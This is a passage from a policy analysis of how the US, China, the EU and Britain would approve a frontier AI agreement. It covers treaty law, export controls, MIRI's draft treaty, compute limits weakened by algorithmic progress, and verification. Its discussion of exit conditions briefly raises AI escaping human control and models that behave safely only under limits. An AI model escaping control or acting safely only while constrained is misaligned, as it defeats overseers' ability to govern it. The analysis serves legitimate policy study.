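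If Trump and Xi agree on a non-binding AI limit, it will face its first serious test by January 2029, when a new American president takes office. Chinese negotiators know that the United States left the Iran deal, so they may refuse any concession they can't take back. The two countries could still make a useful agreement by matching their steps, for example by exchanging reports every three months, so that neither would have conceded much more than the other if one of them stopped. It would be much harder to get China to promise to dismantle data centres, which would take years to rebuild, without stronger evidence that the next president would keep the deal.

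## Whose approval would a frontier AI agreement need?

An agreement on frontier AI could range from a telephone line between two ministries to a limit on AI training, checked by foreign inspectors. An American president could set up the telephone line alone, but a binding limit would need a new law passed by both houses of Congress. Procedures in China, the European Union and Britain give legislators anything from a veto to 21 sitting days in which to object.

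### What a president could do without Congress

| Part of the agreement | Possible under existing American law | Would need an act of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Opening and staffing it | A duty on companies to report incidents |
| Shared testing | Exchanging methods, and testing models that companies offer | Compulsory tests before release |
| Chip controls | Tightening or relaxing export licences | A register of chips inside the United States |
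| Cap on training | Asking companies to respect it | A binding cap |
| Foreign inspections | Visits to federal sites, or to private ones whose owners agree | A right to enter private data centres |

The incident channel is the easiest part to approve. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Moscow–Washington hotline with a memorandum that took effect on signature, without a Senate vote. But officials can share only the incidents they know about, and no general federal law requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models.

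Shared testing is nearly as easy while companies cooperate. On 29 September six of them signed a one-page White House accord accepting audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The administration also has an unpublished framework for testing models before release. It is unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). If it does, a president who wanted joint tests with China would have to change the framework first, but could do so without Congress.

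US export-control law gives the executive wide power over which chips leave the country. A president could agree with China to keep advanced chips from third countries, or offer China more of them, unless Congress passed a law to prevent it. That power doesn't cover tracking chips within the country, because moving a chip between two data centres in Texas isn't an export.

No existing US statute clearly lets the government forbid a domestic training run. The closest precedent is Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report runs above 10²⁶ calculations. The order did not cap the size of training runs, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

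The US Constitution also protects companies from unreasonable searches, so a president can't simply promise that Chinese inspectors may enter a private data centre. The Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit chemical plants, raised the same problem. The Senate approved it in April 1997, but Congress also had to pass a law setting the terms of entry, including a warrant when an owner refuses. It did so in October 1998, about a year and a half after the treaty took effect. The law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If Congress put the same exception into an AI law, China would probably want one too, and each country could then keep inspectors out of the data centres that the other most wanted to see.

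### The export controls on Anthropic's models

The Trump administration has already stretched export controls a long way. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use its Mythos and Fable models. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody.

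The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

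Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also advised companies that using software remotely is not an export. A bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that the department doesn't have that power yet, but this is weak evidence, since legislators sometimes write bills to confirm a power that already exists. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the old categories fit badly because a company can keep a model's weights in the United States while people everywhere use the model through the cloud.

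An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the letter exceeded the government's authority. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and four days later the department lifted the controls on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The controls had lasted 18 days, too short a time for courts to settle whether they were lawful. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned that such decisions could add up to a system of rules before anyone had defined it as one.

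The episode is good evidence that a president can take a released model off the market quickly, at least for a while. It is much weaker evidence that a president could cap training, because a company that trains a model in Texas and keeps it there exports nothing. Officials could hinder the company by demanding licences for its foreign staff, as they did in June, but a team of Americans could continue the training. Just Security argued that a compulsory licensing system would need either an existing statute or a new one, and that courts would quickly stop an administration that had neither.

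Informal pressure may achieve more than the law. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the testing framework "voluntary" in name only. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, a senior official on the White House's AI task force, expects the government to use export controls again on a company that doesn't cooperate. A president might therefore get American developers to respect a cap without a statute. But China would have little reason to rely on rules it couldn't read.

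### When a limit on AI is also a limit on arms

A separate rule covers military systems. Section 2573(b) of title 22 of the US Code forbids any action under an act of Congress that would oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". Such a limit requires either a treaty or a further law authorising it.

In 1972 President Richard Nixon used both routes for agreements he had signed on the same day. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the two-thirds majority that treaties require, and both houses passed a joint resolution approving a five-year freeze on missile launchers. The Justice Department has concluded that Congress can authorise a president to change American obligations under an existing arms control treaty. In the earlier worked example, using a statute instead of a treaty raises the strictest limit that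 could pass from 6.7 to just under 10.

The statute could also authorise an agreement in advance, which is one of the methods the Congressional Research Service (2023) describes. A law passed before talks began could satisfy the rule by allowing the president to accept a limit on military AI within stated bounds.

It is much less clear which AI agreements the rule covers. The rule concerns obligations, so it doesn't cover the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in major military operations while that is non-binding. If the two countries made the understanding binding, senators could argue that it limited what the armed forces may do. The president's lawyers could answer that the United States would keep every weapon it has, and that Pentagon policy has long called for human judgement over the use of force.

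A cap on training is harder to classify, because the same general-purpose model might write software for a bank and find weaknesses in an enemy's air defences. A cap that exempted the Defense Department would probably fall outside the rule. One that limited the department's training runs, or kept its contractors from building better models for it, would be much more likely to need a treaty or a statute. A president could avoid the vote by making the exemption broad, but China would then want the same exemption, and the cap might no longer limit the most dangerous systems.

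The rule also has a gap, because it covers only action under acts of Congress. A president might try to avoid it by claiming to act under constitutional powers alone. But that would defy the evident wishes of Congress, and Justice Jackson wrote that presidential authority is weakest in that situation.

### China, where the legislature doesn't oppose the leadership

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratification. It has about 170 members and usually meets every two months. The full congress meets once a year.

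China's 1990 law on treaty procedure lists the kinds of agreement that the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress must approve. They include political treaties, treaties on borders and extradition, agreements that conflict with Chinese law, and any agreement that the parties have made subject to ratification. After signature, the foreign ministry and other ministries concerned send the text to the State Council, China's cabinet, which examines it and passes it to the committee. If the committee approves, the president ratifies the agreement. The State Council can approve many lesser agreements itself, and the most routine ones only have to be filed.

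An agreement to set up an incident channel would therefore probably not go to the Standing Committee. One that allowed foreign inspections probably would, because inspections would be hard to reconcile with Chinese law on state secrets and on sending data abroad.

The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress is very unlikely to refuse an agreement that Xi Jinping has made, because the Communist Party's leaders settle important questions before the committee meets. It has occasionally held up domestic bills. In April 1999, an amendment to the Highway Law meant to replace road fees with a fuel tax fell one vote short, but the committee passed it six months later.

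China's legislature tends to time its votes on treaties to follow the leaders' diplomacy. It approved the Paris Agreement on 3 September 2016, the day Xi Jinping and Barack Obama announced in Hangzhou that both countries were joining. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but still has not ratified it. Officials have said for years that the legislature is considering it, but China's leaders are more likely waiting for the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Chinese diplomats can thus cite their legislature as a reason for delay, even if few foreigners believe them.

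The constraints that matter in China come mostly from several powerful organisations whose cooperation an AI agreement would need. Putnam's broad sense of ratification includes the consent of ministries. The armed forces and the Ministry of State Security would have to tolerate inspectors. A training cap would hurt technology companies and the provincial governments that have invested in data centres. Xi could overrule any of them, but he might not want to overrule them all at once, and officials who lost the argument could carry out the agreement slowly.

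An American negotiator can estimate how many senators oppose a clause but has no comparable way to measure opposition in the Chinese military. If Chinese diplomats said that the army would never accept inspections, that could be true or a bluff. A published regulation on training, or an order assigning a named agency to receive inspectors, would be more informative than any vote by the Standing Committee, because it would show that the officials who had to carry out the agreement had begun to prepare.

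### The European Union and Britain

The EU makes international agreements under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The European Commission recommends talks, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member governments, decides whether to open them. The Council can issue negotiating directives and name a committee that the negotiators must consult. It later authorises the signature and then concludes the agreement, which is the EU's equivalent of ratification.

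The European Parliament has no vote on the mandate, but it has a right to full information at every stage, which the EU's Court of Justice enforces. In 2014 the court annulled the Council's decision on an agreement with Mauritius about handing over suspected pirates, because the Council had taken three months to inform Parliament.

The European Parliament must consent to agreements in fields where it shares lawmaking power with the Council, but it can't amend them. Those fields would cover most subjects in the EU's AI Act. An agreement purely on foreign and security policy doesn't need Parliament's consent. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so if an AI agreement covered military systems, the 27 countries would probably have to approve it separately, many through their own parliaments.

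Members of the European Parliament can still express a view early. In November 2026 they passed a resolution calling for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with global security implications, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The vote was 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions. The resolution also covered elections, public administration and European technology, so the vote is a poor guide to what members would accept in an agreement on training limits.

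In Britain, the government negotiates, signs and ratifies treaties on its own authority. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, it must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying. If the House of Commons votes against ratification in that period, the government must give its reasons for going ahead and wait another 21 sitting days, and the Commons can object again each time. If only the House of Lords objects, the government just has to explain why it still wants to ratify. But ministers don't have to provide time for a vote in either house. MPs got to vote on the Brexit agreement because they had required it in a separate law. A treaty also doesn't change British law by itself, so a binding cap on training would need an act of Parliament, and MPs could amend the bill.

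### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One binding AI treaty has already gone through some of these procedures. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention requires its members to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has no compute threshold or foreign inspections, so governments should find it much easier to approve than a limit on training.

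Domestic approval affected the talks from the start. Hoxtell (2025), drawing on interviews with participants, reports in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that the European Commission deliberately slowed the talks until the Council gave it a mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiation began only the following spring. The mandate didn't include national security. The American delegation wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that a government such as China's could not join without accepting limits on its security services. The Americans eventually accepted that the EU and other states would not change their position, and the convention exempts national security. This looks like an example of the Schelling conjecture, which holds that domestic constraints can strengthen a negotiator's position, although many European governments wanted the exemption anyway and might have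 won it without a mandate.

The American delegation had little room to negotiate over private companies. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a country exempted itself. The Americans insisted they could accept binding duties only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf. Congress was still debating AI regulation, and the Biden administration had little power over other companies' use of AI. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, thinks the United States might otherwise have left the talks.

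The EU gave way, and the final text requires each country to address the risks from private companies but lets it choose between applying the convention to them and taking other measures. Each country must declare its choice. The EU and Norway have chosen to apply the convention, and Ukraine has chosen other measures, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU was more willing to accept a weak treaty because its AI Act already regulated companies in Europe. In its declaration, the EU says it will apply the convention to them through the act. The United States had no such domestic law, which limited what it could offer.

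Even with that law in place, the EU took 20 months to ratify:

- The Council authorised the signature on 28 August 2024, a week before the EU signed, as the European Commission (2025) records.
- The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025.
- Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament backs EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). (Despite the title, the EU had signed 18 months earlier and now needed consent to be bound.)
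- The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

The convention takes effect at least three months after its fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, but in late September only the EU had ratified, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The convention therefore can't take effect before 2027. No EU country has signed separately, so the three Council of Europe members will have to come from the 15 other European signatories, such as Britain, Norway and Switzerland.

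Slow domestic procedures are one likely reason for the delay. Portfolio adds that some governments may be wary of the members' conference, which would begin interpreting the convention once it took effect. It also cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who argues that governments gain a good reputation by signing without having to change much at home.

The United States signed on the first day and has taken no further step since, according to the Dutch database. Hoxtell considers ratification under Trump highly unlikely. Britain, Canada and Japan have also signed without ratifying. The looser terms on companies have therefore helped win four signatures but no ratifications so far, and the only party that has ratified wanted stricter terms. A later American president could still join on the terms Biden's negotiators obtained. But in talks on a training limit, other governments would have good reason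 to ask for a sign of support from Congress before weakening the text to keep the United States in.

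## How does the pace of AI change the best time to vote?

The Council of Europe's AI convention contains no technical limits, so its terms stayed mostly current during the 20 months the EU took to ratify it. A limit on training compute would become less effective over the same period, because developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount of computing. If legislators approve a specific limit early, it may be out of date when the agreement takes effect, but if they wait for a finished text, companies may already have trained the models the limit was meant to prevent.

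### What legislators would approve in MIRI's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is far stricter than anything the United States and China have discussed, but it is a useful example because it contains specific numbers and procedures for a legislature to consider.

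| Training run, in calculations | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Above 10²³, to train an existing model further | Prohibited |

A cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10²² calculations in about a week. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the draft would prohibit anyone from training a similar model the same way.

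An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would manage the details, and its head could change the training limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council could also amend the agreement itself, and amendments would take effect as soon as its members agreed. Other countries could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years but would have no vote.

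None of the draft's fifteen articles, as MIRI's *Summary* describes them, covers ratification or entry into force, the step that matters most for the timing of votes. Yet some of the draft's deadlines depend on when it takes effect. For example, countries would have 120 days from that date to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty without an entry-into-force clause takes effect once all the states that negotiated it have consented, so one slow legislature could hold up the rest. Negotiators would probably add a clause letting the agreement start with the United States and China.

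A senator who voted for this text would therefore approve both today's limits and a procedure for replacing them without another vote. The senator would also accept that members may use cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military force to stop a country from developing superintelligence. The draft doesn't require such action, but senators who know about the dispute over Article 10 of the League Covenant would examine the clause closely.

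MIRI doesn't expect countries to adopt the full agreement at once. An appendix describes one possible path, which begins with a joint declaration by the two leaders. The governments then exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other of large training runs. Next they negotiate limits while testing ways to check them, and only then conclude the full agreement. An American president could take many of the early steps without Congress. Congress would have better evidence if it voted after the joint tests, but the tests would take time.

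### How quickly a fixed limit weakens

MIRI cites the 1974 nuclear test treaty, which capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical limits. The Senate took 16 years to approve the treaty, but the delay didn't weaken the limit, because a kiloton was the same amount of energy in 1990 as in 1974.

A limit on calculations becomes looser as the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls. If it falls by a factor of *g* each year, a limit that takes *t* years to come into force will allow models that would have needed *g*ᵗ times as many calculations when the negotiators chose it. MIRI's draft uses *g* = 3, from a 2024 study. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ calculations would, after two years, allow models that would originally have needed 9 × 10²⁴.

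Researchers disagree widely about *g*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2 to 6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 3.22, but bases this on the falling price of running models rather than the cost of training them. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is about 10. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at how quickly later models matched earlier ones with less computing. It found factors of 16 or 60 for 2023 to 2025, depending on how the data were combined, and its forecast for the following year was about 20.

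| Source | Factor per year | Range | Effect of a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | None given | 2 to 6 | 4 to 36 times |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 | About 10 times |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | 100 times |
| MIRI | 20 | 2 to 200 | 400 times |

Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Companies often don't publish how much computing they used, and the tests for comparing models soon become too easy. Ho also points out that a factor of 10 a year implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. Better algorithms alone seem unlikely to explain a gain that large, so Ho attributes much of it to better training data.

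A cap on training might slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some improvements help much more at larger scales. Two of them, the switch to the transformer (the design behind current language models) and a better balance between a model's size and its training data, may explain most of the measured gains from 2017 to 2023. If companies couldn't increase the scale, they would gain less from such improvements. But a cap can't have this effect while it is still waiting for a vote.

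Delay also lets companies train larger models before the limit applies. The computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continued for two years, the largest run would use 25 times as much computing, which at *g* = 3 is equivalent to 225 times as much with today's methods. MIRI's draft would let companies keep using models they trained before the agreement. It also warns that limits on training are no longer enough once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous to run.

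### Stale terms or late approval

Suppose Congress authorised a limit of 10²⁴ in January 2027 and the two governments reached an agreement in January 2029. At *g* = 3, the president could accept a limit nine times looser in effect than Congress intended. To restore the original effect, negotiators would need a limit of about 1.1 × 10²³, which American companies would oppose because Congress had already accepted a higher one.

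If Congress instead waited for the text and then took 14 months, as the Senate did with START, the number would weaken by a factor of 3.6 between signature and approval. Negotiators could choose a lower number to allow for this, but they would have to guess both *g* and the date of the vote.

They could also write a schedule into the agreement that divides the limit by three every year. After two years, the limit would still be about 11 times weaker than they intended if *g* were 10, and more than twice as strict as they intended if *g* were 2.

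Other terms last longer than the numerical limit. Congress could decide early whether inspection rights must be equal, who may change the limit and how far, and what penalties companies would face. Better algorithms would give members little reason to revise those decisions. Negotiators have four main ways to deal with the limit going out of date.

| Remedy | Does it keep the limit up to date? | Does it start the limit sooner? |
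|---|---|---|
| Framework agreement with a technical annex | Yes, if members can revise the annex quickly | Only if the annex isn't needed to begin |
| Limit that a council can change | Yes, if the council's members agree | No |
| Provisional application | No | Yes, as far as domestic law allows |
| Expiry date and renewed votes | Only at each renewal | No, but it may make the first vote easier to win |

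No single remedy reliably solves both problems, so an agreement would probably need more than one.

### A framework that is waiting for its annex

The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement is a current test of the first remedy. WHO member states adopted it in May 2025 but left one of the hardest subjects for an annex, which is to set rules for sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. According to Health Policy Watch's *The pandemic agreement is adopted entry into force awaits an annex*, the main text contains only principles on this subject and doesn't settle what countries and companies must do.

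The resolution that set up the annex talks called for a result in time for the 2026 World Health Assembly ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). Negotiators missed that date and asked to continue until May 2027 (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*). In July 2026 they were still discussing the contracts that would support the access and benefit-sharing system. Rich countries also wanted to let users obtain genetic sequences anonymously (Hindustan Times, *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*). Poorer countries would then struggle to hold companies to any promise to share vaccines.

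The talks have since made progress. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirmed in November that governments still aim to finish by May 2027. They plan three more rounds between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*.

No legislature can approve the pandemic agreement yet, because countries can't sign it until the Assembly adopts the annex. It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, and the United States has said it won't take part, according to UN Geneva's *nations adopt historic pledge guard against future pandemics* (2025). Postponing the annex let governments adopt a text in 2025 that they might otherwise have lost, but a year and a half later the agreement still doesn't bind any country.

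Two countries might finish an annex sooner than the WHO's more than 190 members. Agreeing on a framework first and an annex later would still be risky for AI if the countries only promised to limit training in the framework and left the threshold and inspections to the annex. Senators could wait for the annex, which would save no time, or approve a framework that didn't yet restrict any company.

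By contrast, the first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, could take effect without the Montreal Protocol of 1987, but it didn't require countries to cut their emissions. Lennart Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that ozone depletion was much slower than AI development, so countries can't wait as long to restrict AI. Finke would put a limit into force at the start and postpone the rules for relaxing it. If the later talks failed, the limit would stay in force until the agreement expired, whereas under the WHO's design nothing would be in force.

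### Limits that a council can change

MIRI's draft would let the council revise the limits by consensus, which MIRI argues would protect them from pressure to relax. The rule would make the numbers hard to raise, but as algorithms improve, the council has to lower them just to keep the limits equally strict. A government that wanted looser limits could get them by blocking every change. An emergency cut would lapse after 30 days.

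Negotiators could reverse this by making the limit fall by a set factor each year unless both countries agreed to keep it unchanged. The country that wanted a looser limit would then need the other's consent. MIRI also proposes slowing the improvement itself by banning research into much more efficient training. That ban would be harder to check than a limit on large data centres, because a few researchers can work on an algorithm without using many chips.

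Critics can fairly object that adjustable limits escape democratic control. Suppose senators approved a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and the council later lowered it to 10²⁰, which a cluster of 16 H100s would reach in under two hours. The ban would then cover universities and small firms as well as the largest AI companies, without another vote. Two leaders who both wanted faster development could also raise the limit until it restricted nobody.

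American judges have shared part of this concern. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that some later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members were not enforceable law in the United States. The court thought treating them as law would raise serious constitutional problems, because it would let an international body make American law.

Supporters can reply that the effect of a fixed limit also changes as algorithms improve, without a vote. The United States would have a veto in the council, so China couldn't impose a new limit on it. Congress would mainly be giving power to the president, as it often does in domestic law, and it could set bounds on that power. It could let the president agree to any ban between 10²² and 10²⁴, for instance, and require a new vote for anything outside that range. If the council used the whole range to offset better algorithms, the range would last just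 over four years at *g* = 3 and two years at *g* = 10.

The Montreal Protocol divides decisions in a similar way. Its members can speed up cuts to chemicals it already covers without each country ratifying the change. To add new chemicals, as they did with HFCs at Kigali, they need an amendment that countries ratify separately.

This reply works well for Congress but less well for other legislatures. If Britain joined MIRI's agreement, the United States and China could amend it without British consent, and Parliament's main remedy would be to press the government to leave. Britain would have good reason to demand a seat on the council or the right to reject amendments.

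Congress could also set different voting rules for raising and lowering the limit, depending on which mistake members think would be harder to repair. Members who fear falling behind would want a vote before the council lowered it, while those who fear a catastrophe would want one before the council raised it, since nobody can reliably recall a dangerous model once its weights have spread.

### Starting before the final vote

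Applying the agreement provisionally could stop companies from rushing to complete large training runs between signature and approval. Any numerical limit in the agreement would still go out of date, but companies would have fewer large models to keep when the full agreement took effect.

In the United States, this remedy would require an early vote to authorise the cap. Congress could pass a law that allowed the president to enforce a signed cap for, say, 180 days while members considered the text. If they did nothing, the cap would lapse. That would give supporters a reason to act quickly, but it would also let opponents win by delaying. Guaranteeing a fast-track vote within the same 180 days would remove much of the opponents' advantage.

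Some provisions are unsuitable for a trial period. Companies could pause a training run and restart it if Congress rejected the agreement, but they would find it much harder to move thousands of chips back out of monitored buildings. China would also keep whatever its inspectors had learned there.

### When should the limits end?

An expiry date could make the first vote easier, because legislators wouldn't be approving a permanent restriction. Finke recommends a five-year term. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If member countries couldn't agree on the conditions before the term ended, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

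Finke judged possible conditions by four standards. The first two are accuracy, meaning that countries meet the condition only when the danger has fallen, and verifiability, meaning that there is little doubt about whether they have met it. The other two are how much freedom the condition would leave to governments and whether earlier treaties had used it successfully. The table gives five of the seven types of condition.

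| Condition for relaxing or leaving | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for governments | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

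These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they show why Finke wouldn't choose the conditions immediately. Progress in safety is the most accurate type of condition, but experts don't yet agree on how to measure it. A lack of incidents is easier to confirm, but models that behave safely under a limit might not do so without one. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose.

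Earlier treaties offer little help. Finke examined START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and several others, and found none that listed specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most of their exit clauses cover countries that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

A fixed date has its own drawbacks. Finke expects that if companies thought the limit would lapse, they would use the last months to prepare for larger training runs. They would also know when to lobby governments. At *g* = 3, a fixed limit would become 243 times weaker over five years without the countries formally deciding to relax it. A five-year term therefore needs an adjustable limit or a review well before the end.

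An expiry date doesn't guarantee another vote, either. In 2021 the American and Russian presidents extended New START by five years. Russia's parliament approved the extension, but the US Senate didn't vote again, because the treaty it had approved in 2010 already allowed an extension. If Congress wanted to vote on renewing an AI agreement, it would have to require that vote when it first approved the text.

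Finke would also let countries leave early after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke mainly has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly builds enough computing power to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. If no outside country could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

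Under MIRI's draft, a country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. These terms would deter countries from leaving to restart the race, but they could also deter them from joining. The Senate would be very unlikely to accept a treaty that the United States could leave only by giving up most of its AI industry.

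Finke's shorter notice period would be easier to approve, but it would leave Congress only four months to respond if a president decided to withdraw. Members who wanted a say could use the law approving the agreement to require congressional consent for withdrawal. A 2023 law has a similar requirement for NATO, but it is untested.

### Voting before anyone has proved that inspections work

Legislators can decide some questions about verification before experts have tested it. They can say what Chinese inspectors may see in American data centres, insist on equal access in China and set rules to protect trade secrets. They can also decide how confident they need to be that inspectors would catch cheating. In the earlier example, China did better by complying than by cheating only if the chance of being caught was above 60%. Congress could choose such a standard early, but it would need tests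 to know whether inspectors could meet it.

The answer depends on the size of the site inspectors have to find. MIRI's draft estimates how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ calculations.

| H100 chips in a hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | When monitoring would cover clusters this large |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 1 day | Day 1 |
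| 1,000 | About 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | About 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | About 2 years | Year 2 |

MIRI thinks intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s from their size and power use. They would depend more on sales records, interviews and informants to find smaller ones. The schedule assumes that governments prepare before the agreement starts and cooperate once it does. Nobody has tried this schedule. MIRI estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

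Better algorithms would make the task harder. At *g* = 3, a cluster of 100 chips could do in 13 days what would have taken it four months two years earlier. If reliably finding clusters of 1,000 chips was good enough in 2027, a search method would have to find clusters of about 110 by 2029. Safeguards built into the chips could eventually help. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and knows of little progress since then.

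The nuclear test treaty of 1974 is an encouraging precedent for testing verification before a vote. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured an explosion at the other country's test site. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules, and in September 1990 the Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0. The joint experiment wasn't the only reason, since relations between the two countries had also improved greatly by then.

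The United States and China could run a similar experiment at one ordinary data centre in each country, so neither would have to reveal a secret site. The host would mix permitted work with a few small training runs of a kind the agreement would ban, and the visiting inspectors would have to identify those runs. This would test whether inspectors can tell what known chips are doing, but not whether they can find hidden chips.

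Congress could vote before the results are in by approving an agreement whose limit would take effect only after inspectors passed a specified test. This condition would need the same deadline and published findings as a domestic law that waits for China to act. The test should define what inspectors must detect by the models' ability rather than by a fixed number of chips, and testers should repeat it every year as the number of chips needed for that ability falls.
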